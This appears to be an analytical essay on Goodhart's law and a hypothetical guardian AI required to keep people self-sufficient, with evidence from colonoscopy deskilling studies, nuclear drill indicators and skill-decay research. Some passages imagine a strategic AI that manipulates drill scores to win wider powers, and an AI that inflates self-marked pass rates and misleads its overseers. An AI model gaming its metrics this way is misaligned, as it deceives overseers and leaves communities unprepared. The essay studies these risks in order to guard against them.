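# Goodhart's law and an AI's mandate to keep humans self-sufficient

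## The mandate, its metrics and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Economists first applied it to monetary policy, and others have since applied it to education, public administration and machine learning. It is also relevant to a thought experiment about very capable AI that involves measuring how well people would manage if the AI stopped working.

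A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI that protects people and runs the systems they depend on, such as water, power and medicine. The idea comes from writing on catastrophic risk. Its proponents argue that some future technologies could do irreversible damage in a single accident or attack, that human institutions are too slow to foresee every such danger, and that only a far more capable system could prevent them all.

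A guardian AI that worked well would create a danger by making people dependent on it. People who never have to dose a reservoir or restart a power grid stop practising, and they retire without leaving trained successors. If the AI then failed, through a fault or an attack, the worst of the harm would come from having nobody who could restore the service by hand. Dependence would also weaken people's political power over the AI, because they cannot credibly threaten to switch it off if they cannot run their own water supply.

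One proposed remedy is a self-sufficiency mandate, a standing requirement that the guardian AI keep people able to survive and run essential systems without it. Its appeal is that people would keep the AI's protection and have skills to fall back on if they lost it. The mandate's true goal is unaided competence, meaning how well people would cope if the AI failed without warning.

The mandate, like the guardian AI, is hypothetical. No government or company has imposed one, so there is no record of compliance to study. The evidence has to come from the theory of Goodhart's law, emergency training among humans and experiments with much weaker AI systems, each of which applies only partly to the mandate.

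### Do skills fade beside a working AI?

The mandate is needed only if people lose skills they don't practise, and research on aviation suggests that they do. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites work showing that pilots in automated cockpits lose flying skills they seldom practise, especially cognitive ones such as navigation and recall of procedures. There is less evidence from workplaces that use AI. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study.

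That study is Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly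 28 years of experience.

With the software on, the rate in the later period was 25.3%. To a manager comparing AI days with non-AI days over that winter, the software would have seemed to help, and the manager would have missed that both rates were below the earlier one.

The study was observational, so the fall could have other explanations. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the adjustment recorded age only as under or over 60. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as chance alone would tend to produce, although they fell at all four.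 The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The study is therefore a warning sign, but a poor basis for estimating how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. The seven less experienced doctors found more with AI, and their unassisted results afterwards did not differ significantly from their initial ones.

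Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing. The Polish doctors worked unassisted during the same weeks in which they were using AI, while the Norwegian doctors did so after the AI had gone. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But if a guardian AI failed without warning, people would be closer to the Polish position, because they would have to act at once with the habits they had formed while using it. If their skills took months of practice to return, that would be too late for a town without water. The doctors in both countries also still performed the whole examination themselves, and the software only pointed things out. A guardian AI would take over the entire job, perhaps for decades, and we cannot tell from either study how much skill would survive that.

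### The water plant

A hypothetical district draws its drinking water from a single treatment plant run by a guardian AI. The AI sets the chemical doses, starts and stops the pumps, and corrects faults before anyone notices them. Six crews of operators take turns on call. To meet the mandate, the AI holds a manual-restart drill every quarter, keeps a register of certified operators and records how long each restart takes. The goal is for whichever crew is on call to be able to restart the plant after an unannounced AI failure, perhaps at night in a hard frost, with a fault nobody has rehearsed and no AI to ask.

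The overseers, the people or bodies that set the mandate and judge whether the AI meets it, cannot observe that goal directly. The AI has not failed yet, and cutting it off as a test would put the district's water at risk. The closest they can get is an audit trial, an unannounced test of people's competence without AI help, whose result nobody uses as a target. But audit trials cost money and carry some danger, so overseers would probably hold few of them and rely from month to month on metrics, or proxies, which are numbers that stand in for a goal nobody can observe directly.

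The plant has three metrics. The drill pass rate is the share of assessed drill tasks, or of whole drills, that assessors judge successful over a period. The certification count is the number of people who hold a current certificate in an essential skill. The completion time is how long a group takes to finish a set exercise, here bringing the plant back into operation by hand.

These are reasonable choices. A crew that passes its drills is probably better prepared than one that fails them, and a district with forty certified operators is probably safer than one with four. The numbers are used because of this statistical connection, which Goodhart's law gives us reason to doubt.

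### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts the law's origin in a short memoir, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more immediate target to guide policy. Each tended to pick whichever measure of the money supply had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975, many of the relationships between money supply measures and national income had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances explained part of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

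Goodhart stated the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies as the first paper to mention it. Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, an essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) on the auditing of British universities. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models what happens when an algorithm learns from honest data and people then alter, at some cost to themselves, the characteristics it uses to make predictions about them.

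Strathern's sentence doesn't explain why a measure fails once it becomes a target, so it doesn't suggest a remedy. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that the law covers at least four different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, described them in more detail. They apply to the water plant as follows.

- Regressional Goodhart: choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest measurement errors. The AI puts the crew with the best drill score on call for the winter, but part of that score came from an easy fault and a lenient assessor, so the crew will probably do less well in a real failure than its score suggests.
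- Extremal Goodhart: pushing a score far enough reaches conditions where it no longer tracks the goal. A crew that restarts the plant in two hours is usually better than one that needs four, but the only crews that manage it in twenty minutes are those that skip the contamination checks.
- Causal Goodhart: someone acts to raise the score by a route that does not raise the goal. The AI primes the pumps on drill mornings as a safety precaution, and restart times improve although the crews have learned nothing.
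- Adversarial Goodhart: someone with other aims exploits the fact that decisions depend on the metric. A shift manager whose bonus follows the pass rate sends the weakest operators on leave in drill week.

Later sections give the formal model behind each variant. The damage they do depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard someone pushes a metric, whether by choosing among options or by acting on the world. Manheim and Garrabrant single out AI because a more capable system can push harder.

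Selecting by a metric and intervening to raise it can fail in different ways. Suppose the overseers compare two existing training courses and adopt the one whose graduates score higher. This selection doesn't change either course, but the overseers may overestimate the winner. If the AI instead rewrites a course to raise its graduates' scores, this intervention can break the link between score and skill that made the score informative. Regressional and extremal failure need only selection, while causal failure needs intervention. Garrabrant's simple test for causal failure is whether the problem disappears when one merely picks among cases by their scores and does nothing to produce the scores. Adversarial failure can occur through either selection or intervention, and the shift manager causes it through selection by choosing who turns up.

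A guardian AI would both select and intervene most of the time. It selects when it searches ten thousand possible training plans for the one with the highest predicted pass rate, and it intervenes when it puts that plan into practice. The chosen plan may rank first partly because of errors in the prediction, and it may also raise scores without teaching anyone anything. Both failures can therefore occur in a single decision without any bad intent.

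### Three kinds of AI and a double role

How far the trouble depends on the AI's motives is easier to see with three simplified cases.

A well-meaning AI wants people to be competent without its help and does not mislead its overseers. It can still skew a drill's result by accident, for example by putting a crew on call that happens to do well, or by priming the pumps without considering the effect on the recorded time. A score-maximising AI pursues the reported numbers and has no hidden aim. If easier drills are the simplest way to raise the pass rate, it makes the drills easier, and it would admit this if asked. A strategic AI has another goal and manages the numbers to influence its overseers. It might arrange a slight decline if that would persuade them to grant it wider powers over training.

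These cases do not fit neatly into the four variants. Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with other aims, but that may be a human. Operators could cheat to obtain their certificates even if the AI overseeing the register meant well. The score-maximising AI can also count as adversarial, because Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where a regulator sets an incentive and an agent pursues the metric at the goal's expense. They call this a cobra effect, after the story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people in India to breed them. Their definition does not require deceit, so an adversarial failure does not by itself prove that an AI is scheming.

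The overseers judge the AI by the pass rate, the certification count and the restart time. The AI produces these figures itself when it assesses the crews, because it designs and marks the drills, issues the certificates and runs the clock. In Manheim and Garrabrant's vocabulary, it is a regulator towards the crews and an agent towards the overseers. They give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades. If the teacher is the regulator, this is a causal failure, since the grades no longer measure learning. If the teacher is an agent answering to somebody else, they treat it as a different case. The guardian AI is in both positions when it marks a borderline drill as a pass, so it spoils its own information about the crew and also gives the overseers a false figure, whether or not it means to.

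Goodhart remarks that authorities that set a target often want to show they have met it, and may hold back when they notice someone manipulating the result. Overseers who have told the district that its water is safe likewise have a reason not to look too closely at a pass rate of 98%.

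## What pass rates, certificates and completion times record

A 98% pass rate can mislead overseers even if nobody has tried to raise it. Each of the water plant's three metrics measures only part of unaided competence, and this would be true even if the AI meant well. These gaps matter because pressure to raise a score tends to improve whatever it measures, while everything else can decline unnoticed.

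### Pass rates: the nuclear drill indicator

American nuclear power stations offer a close real counterpart to the drill pass rate. Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects them, has tracked their readiness for an accident partly through a figure called Drill/Exercise Performance. It covers three tasks. Staff have to classify the emergency by its severity, notify state or local authorities, and, if the public may be in danger, recommend protective action such as evacuation. Every occasion that calls for one of these tasks is an "opportunity", and staff succeed if they act both accurately and on time, usually within 15 minutes. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

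Drill performance (%) = 100 × successes in the previous eight quarters ÷ opportunities in the previous eight quarters

A plant at 90% or above is in the "green" band and corrects its own shortcomings under routine inspection. Below 90%, the NRC reviews those corrections more closely, and below 70% it gets involved in them.

The plants do most of the marking. They assess their staff in a formal critique after each drill and, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicators* page, submit the results every quarter for inspectors to check. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and the NRC jointly produce the guideline that sets the counting rules. Under the 2013 edition, which applied until the end of 2024, a plant had to name in advance the drills that would count, and it could not drop a result for being bad. If a drill controller coached someone towards the right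 answer, the opportunity counted as a failure. An industry proposal to the NRC objected that a single wrong entry on the notification form failed the whole opportunity, even if the error could not have affected any decision about protecting the public.

Inspectors also watch one full exercise at each plant every two years. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), they don't disclose the weaknesses they notice until the plant has finished its own critique. This shows whether the plant can find its own mistakes, and overseers could use the same method on a guardian AI that marks its own drills. But one exercise supplies only about ten of the roughly 120 opportunities the NRC expects at a typical plant in two years, so the figure still depends mainly on the plant's own judgement.

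The 90% line has a weak statistical basis. NRC staff had no count of past successes, only inspectors' reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997. They assumed that each exercise had contained ten opportunities and that inspectors would have written down any significant failure, so they counted every opportunity without a recorded failure as a success. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. The staff then used the square root of the success rate, which they gave as 9.7, as the standard deviation in percentage points. They subtracted one standard deviation from 96% to get about 87%, which they rounded up to 90%. They subtracted three standard deviations to get 67%, which became the 70% line.

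The NRC concedes that this may not be a rigorous use of the standard deviation, and it isn't, because the square root of a percentage does not measure spread. If the staff had written the rate as 0.96 instead of 96, taking the square root would have given a spread of 98 percentage points. For a plant that succeeds 96% of the time and has 120 independent opportunities, the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of less than 2 points, which would put the threshold at about 94%. The real spread is probably larger, since plants differ and failures tend to cluster in bad drills. The experts who agreed on 90% also defended it as a reasonable policy choice and a high standard that left plants room to fix their own problems. But nobody derived it from evidence of how well a plant that scores 90% would handle an accident.

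### One good team and many extra drills

NRC staff foresaw that a plant might score well without being ready. The rules for the drill indicator did not require different people to take part, so the same team could produce the results every year. That team could also go through many "dress rehearsals" with a coach before anyone assessed it.

Staff also worried that a plant with a falling score could schedule more drills to raise it. One extra drill might be enough. In a worked example in the 2013 guideline, a plant has 75 successes from 84 opportunities, or 89.3%, just outside the green band. If it held one more drill with 12 successes from 12 opportunities, it would have 87 from 96, or 90.6%, and would be back in the band. The nine earlier failures would still count, but they would be a smaller share of the total.

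The NRC considered limiting the number of opportunities that could count but decided against it, reasoning that the aim is proficient staff and extra drills make staff more proficient. No regulation requires a plant to practise more when its performance slips, so it is useful for an indicator to encourage this. The reasoning is sound as long as the extra drills are as hard as the others and reach the people who need them. If they are easier, or the best team does them all, the score can recover while the weakness remains.

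NEI's 2023 draft on emergency preparedness (EP), *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program*, proposes a different way of counting. A plant would count the times it failed to meet an objective over eight quarters, and two failures would take it out of the green band. Extra successes would not lower that count. But each additional drill would be another chance to fail, so a plant worried about its rating would have a reason to practise less.

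The NRC added a participation indicator to deal with the single-team problem. At least 80% of the staff in key emergency positions must have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the previous eight quarters, and their classifications, notifications and recommendations must count towards the success rate. The industry resisted this at first, partly because the indicator measured activity. Some NRC inspectors thought the 80% threshold was too low to mean much.

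The two indicators together are much harder to satisfy with one good team, but an organization can meet both and still have weak teams. One drill in two years is enough for a person to count as a participant. The success rate pools everybody's results, so overseers cannot tell whether the failures are spread evenly or all come from the same shift. At the water plant, five crews out of six would be 83% participation, so the plant could meet the 80% standard while one crew went two years without a drill. That crew might be the one on call when the AI failed.

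### What a green score leaves out

The three tasks in the drill indicator all concern recognising an emergency and communicating it. The NRC lists important areas that the indicator does not cover, including damage control, worker protection and accident assessment, and relies on broad participation and separate inspections to expose weaknesses there. An equivalent figure for the water plant would show whether the crew realised that the AI had failed, told the authorities and advised people to boil their water, but not whether they could restart the pumps. The plant's own drill includes the restart, but someone still has to choose which parts of the drill to score.

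The indicator had some validity when the NRC introduced it. Staff tested it on 1994 to 1997 data from 70 plants, and the plants it picked out were generally those whose emergency preparedness the NRC already thought was deteriorating. It no longer separates plants by colour. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that every indicator outside the green band from 2015 to 2024 concerned plant transients, which are disturbances in a reactor's operation. So no plant's drill performance fell below 90% in those ten years.

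Every plant may really have been ready, or plants may have learned to stay above the threshold, and we can't determine which from the band alone. King reports that emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s. This is good evidence that plants run better, but it concerns preventing emergencies more than responding to them.

King nevertheless recommended inspecting drills, and checking the indicator data behind them, every two years instead of every year, because inspectors had found no significant problems in the area. The Commission agreed to the less frequent drill inspections, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. It also decided that the NRC would eventually stop running its own mock attacks on plants and observe the plants' own exercises instead. The NRC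 will keep at least two resident inspectors at every plant, so outside scrutiny continues. But inspections were cut because they had found no significant problems, and fewer inspections give inspectors fewer chances to find any. Overseers of a guardian AI could also reduce inspections after a few years of good scores, without any encouragement from the AI.

### Certificates and fading skill

The NRC also considered using the amount of emergency training as an indicator but rejected it because completing training does not necessarily ensure performance. A count of certificates has the same weakness, and it gets worse with time. A certificate shows that someone met a standard on a particular day, but it counts until it expires, however much the holder has forgotten.

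The broadest evidence on forgetting is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports on practical skills. People who did not use a skill had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months. Losing half of the gain in speed took about 13 months, and losing half of the gain on measures that combine speed and accuracy took about 11. The dissertation behind this work, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), gives predicted losses in standard deviations. Someone in the middle of a newly trained group who loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th percentile of that group's original performance.

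| Months of little or no use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| 18 | 1.65 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| 24 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 2.07 |

These figures are averages over very different tasks, from laboratory exercises to surgery. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy losses, and only 14 of the 493 gaps that Tatel examined were longer than a year, so the bottom rows are rough estimates. Those rows are still the most relevant to certificates that last two years.

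Many people learn resuscitation, hold a certificate and then never use the skill. In *Retention of first aid and basic life support skills*, de Ruijter, Biersteker and colleagues (2014) invited 120 randomly chosen medical students at a Dutch university, who had all passed a compulsory course, to take a new test. Of the 94 who came after one year, 2% passed both first aid and life support and 68% failed both. Of the 69 who came after two years, 5% passed both and 50% failed both. *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* found that, among workplace first-aiders with two-year renewal dates, many skills had fallen to what might be unacceptable levels before renewal was due, some within 30 days.

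Part of the drop in such studies comes from the pass rule. *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator* reports that only about 11% of laypeople passed three months after training, although the group performed an average of 13 or 14 of the 17 skills adequately. A bystander who gets 13 steps right may be far more useful than no bystander, unless one of the other four is essential. Overseers could therefore judge the same group incompetent or fairly capable, depending on which figure they received.

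*Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, a meta-analysis of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) lessons for children, is more reassuring. It found that skills held up for at least two to four months and that later declines were not statistically significant. How quickly skills decline also depends on the task. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in emergency airway management and defibrillation falls four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. A single renewal period for all essential skills will therefore be too long for some.

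A certification count can therefore rise while current skill falls, even if every certificate is valid and nobody cheats. Suppose the water district gives 40 operators two-year certificates in January, and they then leave the plant to the AI. The following January it certifies ten more, so the register grows from 40 names to 50. But by Tatel's estimate the original 40 have lost an average of 1.18 standard deviations of accuracy, which makes the average loss across all 50 operators 0.94.

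Drills would slow the decline, though perhaps not by much. With one crew per quarterly drill, each of the six crews would practise only once every 18 months. Much more frequent practice does seem to work. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR retraining, describes a Canadian trial with 87 healthcare workers who treat children. One group practised at least monthly with live feedback on their technique, and the other had conventional training. The monthly group improved within three months and kept the improvement at 12 months, when a significantly higher proportion of its members gave excellent CPR than in the other group. Practice on that scale takes time and money, but the trial suggests that overseers would learn more from the date of each operator's last unaided practice than from the number of valid certificates.

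A certification count also doesn't show how skills are spread across shifts and tasks. Forty certified operators are less useful if most of them work the day shift, or if only two can repair a pump. If the AI has replaced the control system since the operators trained, they may remember their training correctly and still not know how to run the plant.

### Completion times

A restart time depends on when somebody decides to start and stop the clock, although it seems the most objective of the three metrics because it needs no assessor's judgement. In nuclear exercises, according to the NRC, the clock for activating an emergency centre starts when staff declare the emergency and stops when the centre is ready to take over its duties. That rule is clear, but it excludes the time staff take to recognise the emergency, which has a separate 15-minute limit. At the water plant, a crew might need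 40 minutes to notice that the AI has stopped dosing the water and another two hours to restart the plant, but if the clock starts when an assessor announces the failure, the recorded time leaves out the 40 minutes.

Completion times can also leave out the time it takes people to arrive. The NRC (2026) procedure for reviewing exercise scenarios normally treats putting participants in place beforehand as unacceptable, but permits it where a complex scenario would otherwise use up the time available, provided the plant documents the reason. This exception is sensible for an exercise that has to fit into a working day, but in a real failure on a frosty night, the drive to the plant might take longer than anything the crew does there.

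Timing the parts of a task separately also leaves out the time between them. The 2013 nuclear guideline allowed a crew in a simulator to fill in the notification form and somebody else to demonstrate the telephone call later. Assessors then added the two times, so the total didn't include the wait while one person looked for the other.

A fast time is much better evidence that a crew knows the procedure well than that the crew followed it correctly, because people can usually go faster by accepting more mistakes. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that researchers have to allow for this trade-off when they interpret changes in performance. Its estimates also suggest that speed may outlast accuracy, so a crew could restart the plant almost as quickly as it did a year ago while making more errors in the chemical doses. That evidence is tentative, since Tatel found that the monthly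 rates of decline for speed and accuracy did not differ significantly. Even so, overseers would need to see the water quality at the end of the restart as well as the time.

They would also need the time from the first attempt. People relearn a skill while they are being tested on it, and the meta-analysis advises researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. If a crew has a practice run in the morning and a timed run in the afternoon, the afternoon time partly reflects what the crew relearned that morning. In a real failure, relearning would be valuable if the district had several days of stored water, but with only a few hours' worth, the first attempt might be the only one that mattered.

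Timed exercises give little evidence of how well a crew can improvise, because assessors can only compare times if every crew faces much the same problem, one that someone has designed and knows the crew can solve. In nuclear drills, the metric can leave out the unfamiliar parts. Plants normally plan protective action for people within ten miles, and under the 2013 guideline a plant could decide before an exercise not to count a recommendation for people further away, because staff would be making that recommendation ad hoc. This made scoring fairer and more consistent, but it also let a plant exclude the decision its staff were least prepared to make. The crew at the water plant would face a similar decision if a valve broke in a way the manual did not cover.

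An average completion time can hide the worst result, because it leaves out crews that never finish. If five crews each restart the plant in three hours and a sixth gives up, the average is three hours. If the sixth crew had instead finished in nine hours, the average would have been four. Overseers who looked only at the average would prefer the results in which one crew could not restart the plant at all.

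Restart times don't measure endurance, because the exercise ends when the plant is running. After a real AI failure, the crews would have to keep it running, perhaps for months. They would need enough people to cover every shift, a way to get the chemicals the AI used to order, and someone to make repairs. A crew that restarts the plant quickly might still be exhausted by the end of the week.

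## Regressional failure: high scores that are partly luck

Even a drill that tested everything a crew would need in a real failure would give some crews the wrong score, because faults and assessors vary. This luck roughly cancels out over many drills, but not among the highest scorers, who are more likely to have been lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four variants and write that no inexact metric can avoid it. Some people deny that it is Goodhart's law, but it can still mislead overseers.

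### How much competence a score implies

Suppose that a district's drill score M is its unaided competence G plus an error:

M = G + error

Suppose also that competence and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that the error averages zero, and that it is independent of competence. The expected competence of a district that scores m is then

E[G | M = m] = μ + b(m − μ), with b = Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(error))

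where μ is the average competence of all districts and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. To derive this, take the straight line that best predicts G from M. Its slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. The covariance is just Var(G), because the error is independent of competence, and the variance of M is Var(G) plus Var(error). Whatever the line fails to predict is uncorrelated with M. Because everything here is normal, it is also independent of M, so the line gives the exact expected competence at every score.

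Suppose true competence averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the drill error also has a standard deviation of 10. Then b is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. A district that scores 90 is 30 points above average, but we should expect only half of that lead to be real, so its expected competence is 75. The true competence of districts scoring 90 varies around 75 with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so fewer than 2% of them have a competence of 90 or more.

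Averaging several drills helps, because independent errors partly cancel. The average of four drills has an error variance of 25 instead of 100, so b rises to 0.8, and a district that averages 90 has an expected competence of 84. But a district that has scored 90 once can't expect three more drills to raise its expected competence to 84. Its expected score in each is 75, so its average will probably fall to about 79, which again gives an expected competence of 75.

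The formula also raises low scores. A district that scores 30 has an expected competence of 45. If the AI gives extra training to such districts, their next scores will rise by 15 points on average even if the training is useless, and the AI might honestly conclude that the training works.

### How noisy real drills are

The example assumes a fairly good drill. If b is 0.5, districts' scores on two separate drills will have a correlation of 0.5, but studies of medical emergencies have found lower correlations. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021), 18 practising anaesthetists each managed two simulated crises while trained specialists rated them. The correlation between a doctor's two scores was 0.21 for teamwork and other behaviour and 0.22 for technical performance. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care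 Medicine*, an analysis of 592 cases from an Australian and New Zealand specialist examination, reports a correlation of 0.30. If b were 0.22, a score of 90 would imply a competence of only about 67.

Sinz and colleagues had a very small sample, and qualified anaesthetists may differ less in skill than plant operators do, which would lower the correlation. But in both studies, differences between cases caused more error than differences between raters. In the examination, differences between cases, including how well each case suited the candidate, accounted for 63% of the variation in scores, and differences in examiners' strictness for less than 4%. Sinz and colleagues found that adding scenarios would reduce the error a lot, and adding raters only a little.

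Part of what looks like luck is real skill at the particular problem that came up. Four drills on the same pump fault would show how well a crew handles that fault, but they wouldn't be four independent measurements of its general competence. Having one assessor mark all four drills causes a similar problem. If half of the error variance came from that assessor, an average score of 90 would imply a competence of 78 instead of 84.

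Candidates would need to handle 11 cases for the examination's reliability to exceed 0.8, which is the value of b for four drills in the example. Each crew at the water plant drills once every 18 months, so 11 drills would take 15 years, and the crew's skills would change in that time.

### Passing by luck

Overseers often ask only whether a score clears a line, such as the 90% line in the nuclear drill indicator. Suppose a crew truly succeeds at 85% of its tasks. If a drill has ten scored tasks, the crew needs at least nine successes, and the probability of that is

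10 × 0.85⁹ × 0.15 + 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 54%

With 120 tasks it needs 108 successes, and the probability of reaching that drops to about 7.5%. A larger sample also makes good crews less likely to fail by chance. A crew that truly succeeds at 95% of tasks will fall short of the 90% threshold about 9% of the time with ten tasks, but less than 1% of the time with 120.

If all six crews at the water plant had a true rate of 85% and faced ten tasks each, about three would pass. A manager would probably conclude that three crews were good and three were bad. These figures also assume that tasks succeed or fail independently. Tasks in the same drill share a fault and an assessor, so 120 tasks from 12 drills give less information than 120 independent tasks.

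Certificates can depend on even less evidence. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) describes a Dutch emergency-care course in which trainee family doctors passed or failed the skills test on one 15-minute scenario with one rater. When eight raters separately marked videos of 22 trainees, their agreement on the scale that decided the result was 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Trainees who failed could retake the test with a different scenario and two raters.

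That second chance is fair to people who were unlucky, but nobody retests those who passed by luck. In the ten-task drill, a second attempt would raise the 85% crew's chance of passing from 54% to 79%, so more crews would be certified without being any more competent.

### Choosing the best of many programmes

The AI also has to choose between training programmes. The more programmes it compares, the more luck is likely to have raised the winner's score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's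 Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction.

With the drill error of 10 points, the best of three equally good programmes would look 8.5 points better than it was, and the best of 30 would look about 20 points better. If the AI searched 10,000 equally good training plans, and its predictions had the same error, the plan with the highest predicted score would look 38 or 39 points better than it was. The AI would predict a competence of almost 99 for a plan that would leave crews at the average of 60. A more capable AI, which can search more plans, could therefore make a worse forecast unless its predictions also improved.

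Real differences between the options reduce the problem. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, and published a correction in 2007 because their original figures had understated the disappointment. In the corrected results, options spaced one standard deviation apart give an expected disappointment of 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.21 and the chooser is right 92% of the time.

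The top-scoring programme can therefore be a good choice even though its score is inflated. Suppose 100 programmes have true values that average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer would score about 95 on average and have a true value of about 78. The AI would be right to adopt it, since 78 is well above the average, but overseers would be wrong to plan for 95. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) treats the overstatement of the winner's value separately from regret, the loss from failing to choose the option that is truly best.

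Automated optimisers already have this problem. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly tests several candidate prompts (instructions for a language model) and keeps the one with the largest measured improvement. Chaining those improvements gives a total gain of 29.4%. The researchers call this figure optimistically biased because each cycle used the same noisy measurement to pick the prompt and to estimate its gain.

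### When higher scores stop helping

In all these examples, a higher score still means higher expected competence. Whether that remains true for extreme scores depends mainly on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a normal distribution, they become rare very fast. Fewer than 1% of the values that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, an enormous error is not much rarer than a large one.

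*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model of a goal plus an error and examines the top scorers as selection becomes stricter. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, stricter selection keeps raising the average value of the goal among those selected, but the score gradually becomes useless for ranking them. In the drill example, average competence is 72 in the top 10% of districts and 79 in the top 1%. The correlation between score and competence is 0.71 across all districts, 0.38 within the top 10% and 0.30 within the top 1%.

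The results are worse if competence has a maximum and the error has a thicker tail. With an exponential error, expected competence rises to a plateau as selection tightens. With a power-law error, whose tail is thicker still, it rises and then falls back to the average. As a rough guide for thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about half of the candidates. To take only the top 1% safely, overseers would need a correlation of 0.99995.

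*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the goal among options scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. One reader of an earlier essay in the same project objected to the word "catastrophic", since an average result is no worse than not selecting at all. But an average result could be a catastrophe for a district whose overseers had closed its emergency water store because the district scored so high.

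Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes by what happens to the goal.

| Outcome | As selection gets stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Scores still track competence, which rises to its maximum | Competence has a heavy tail and the error a light one |
| Benign | Scores stop ranking the top candidates, but competence still rises to its maximum | Both are normal |
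| Weak | Expected competence stays below its maximum | Competence has a maximum and the error is exponential |
| Strong | Expected competence falls to its minimum | The error has a heavy tail, and the least competent tend to have the largest errors |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case in which the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption that error is independent of competence. They found that when both are normally distributed, the outcome remains benign as long as competence varies more than error. The medical results suggest that drills may not meet this condition. Selection could then backfire if assessors' leniency towards weak crews more than made up for the difference in skill.

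### Heavy tails in drill scores

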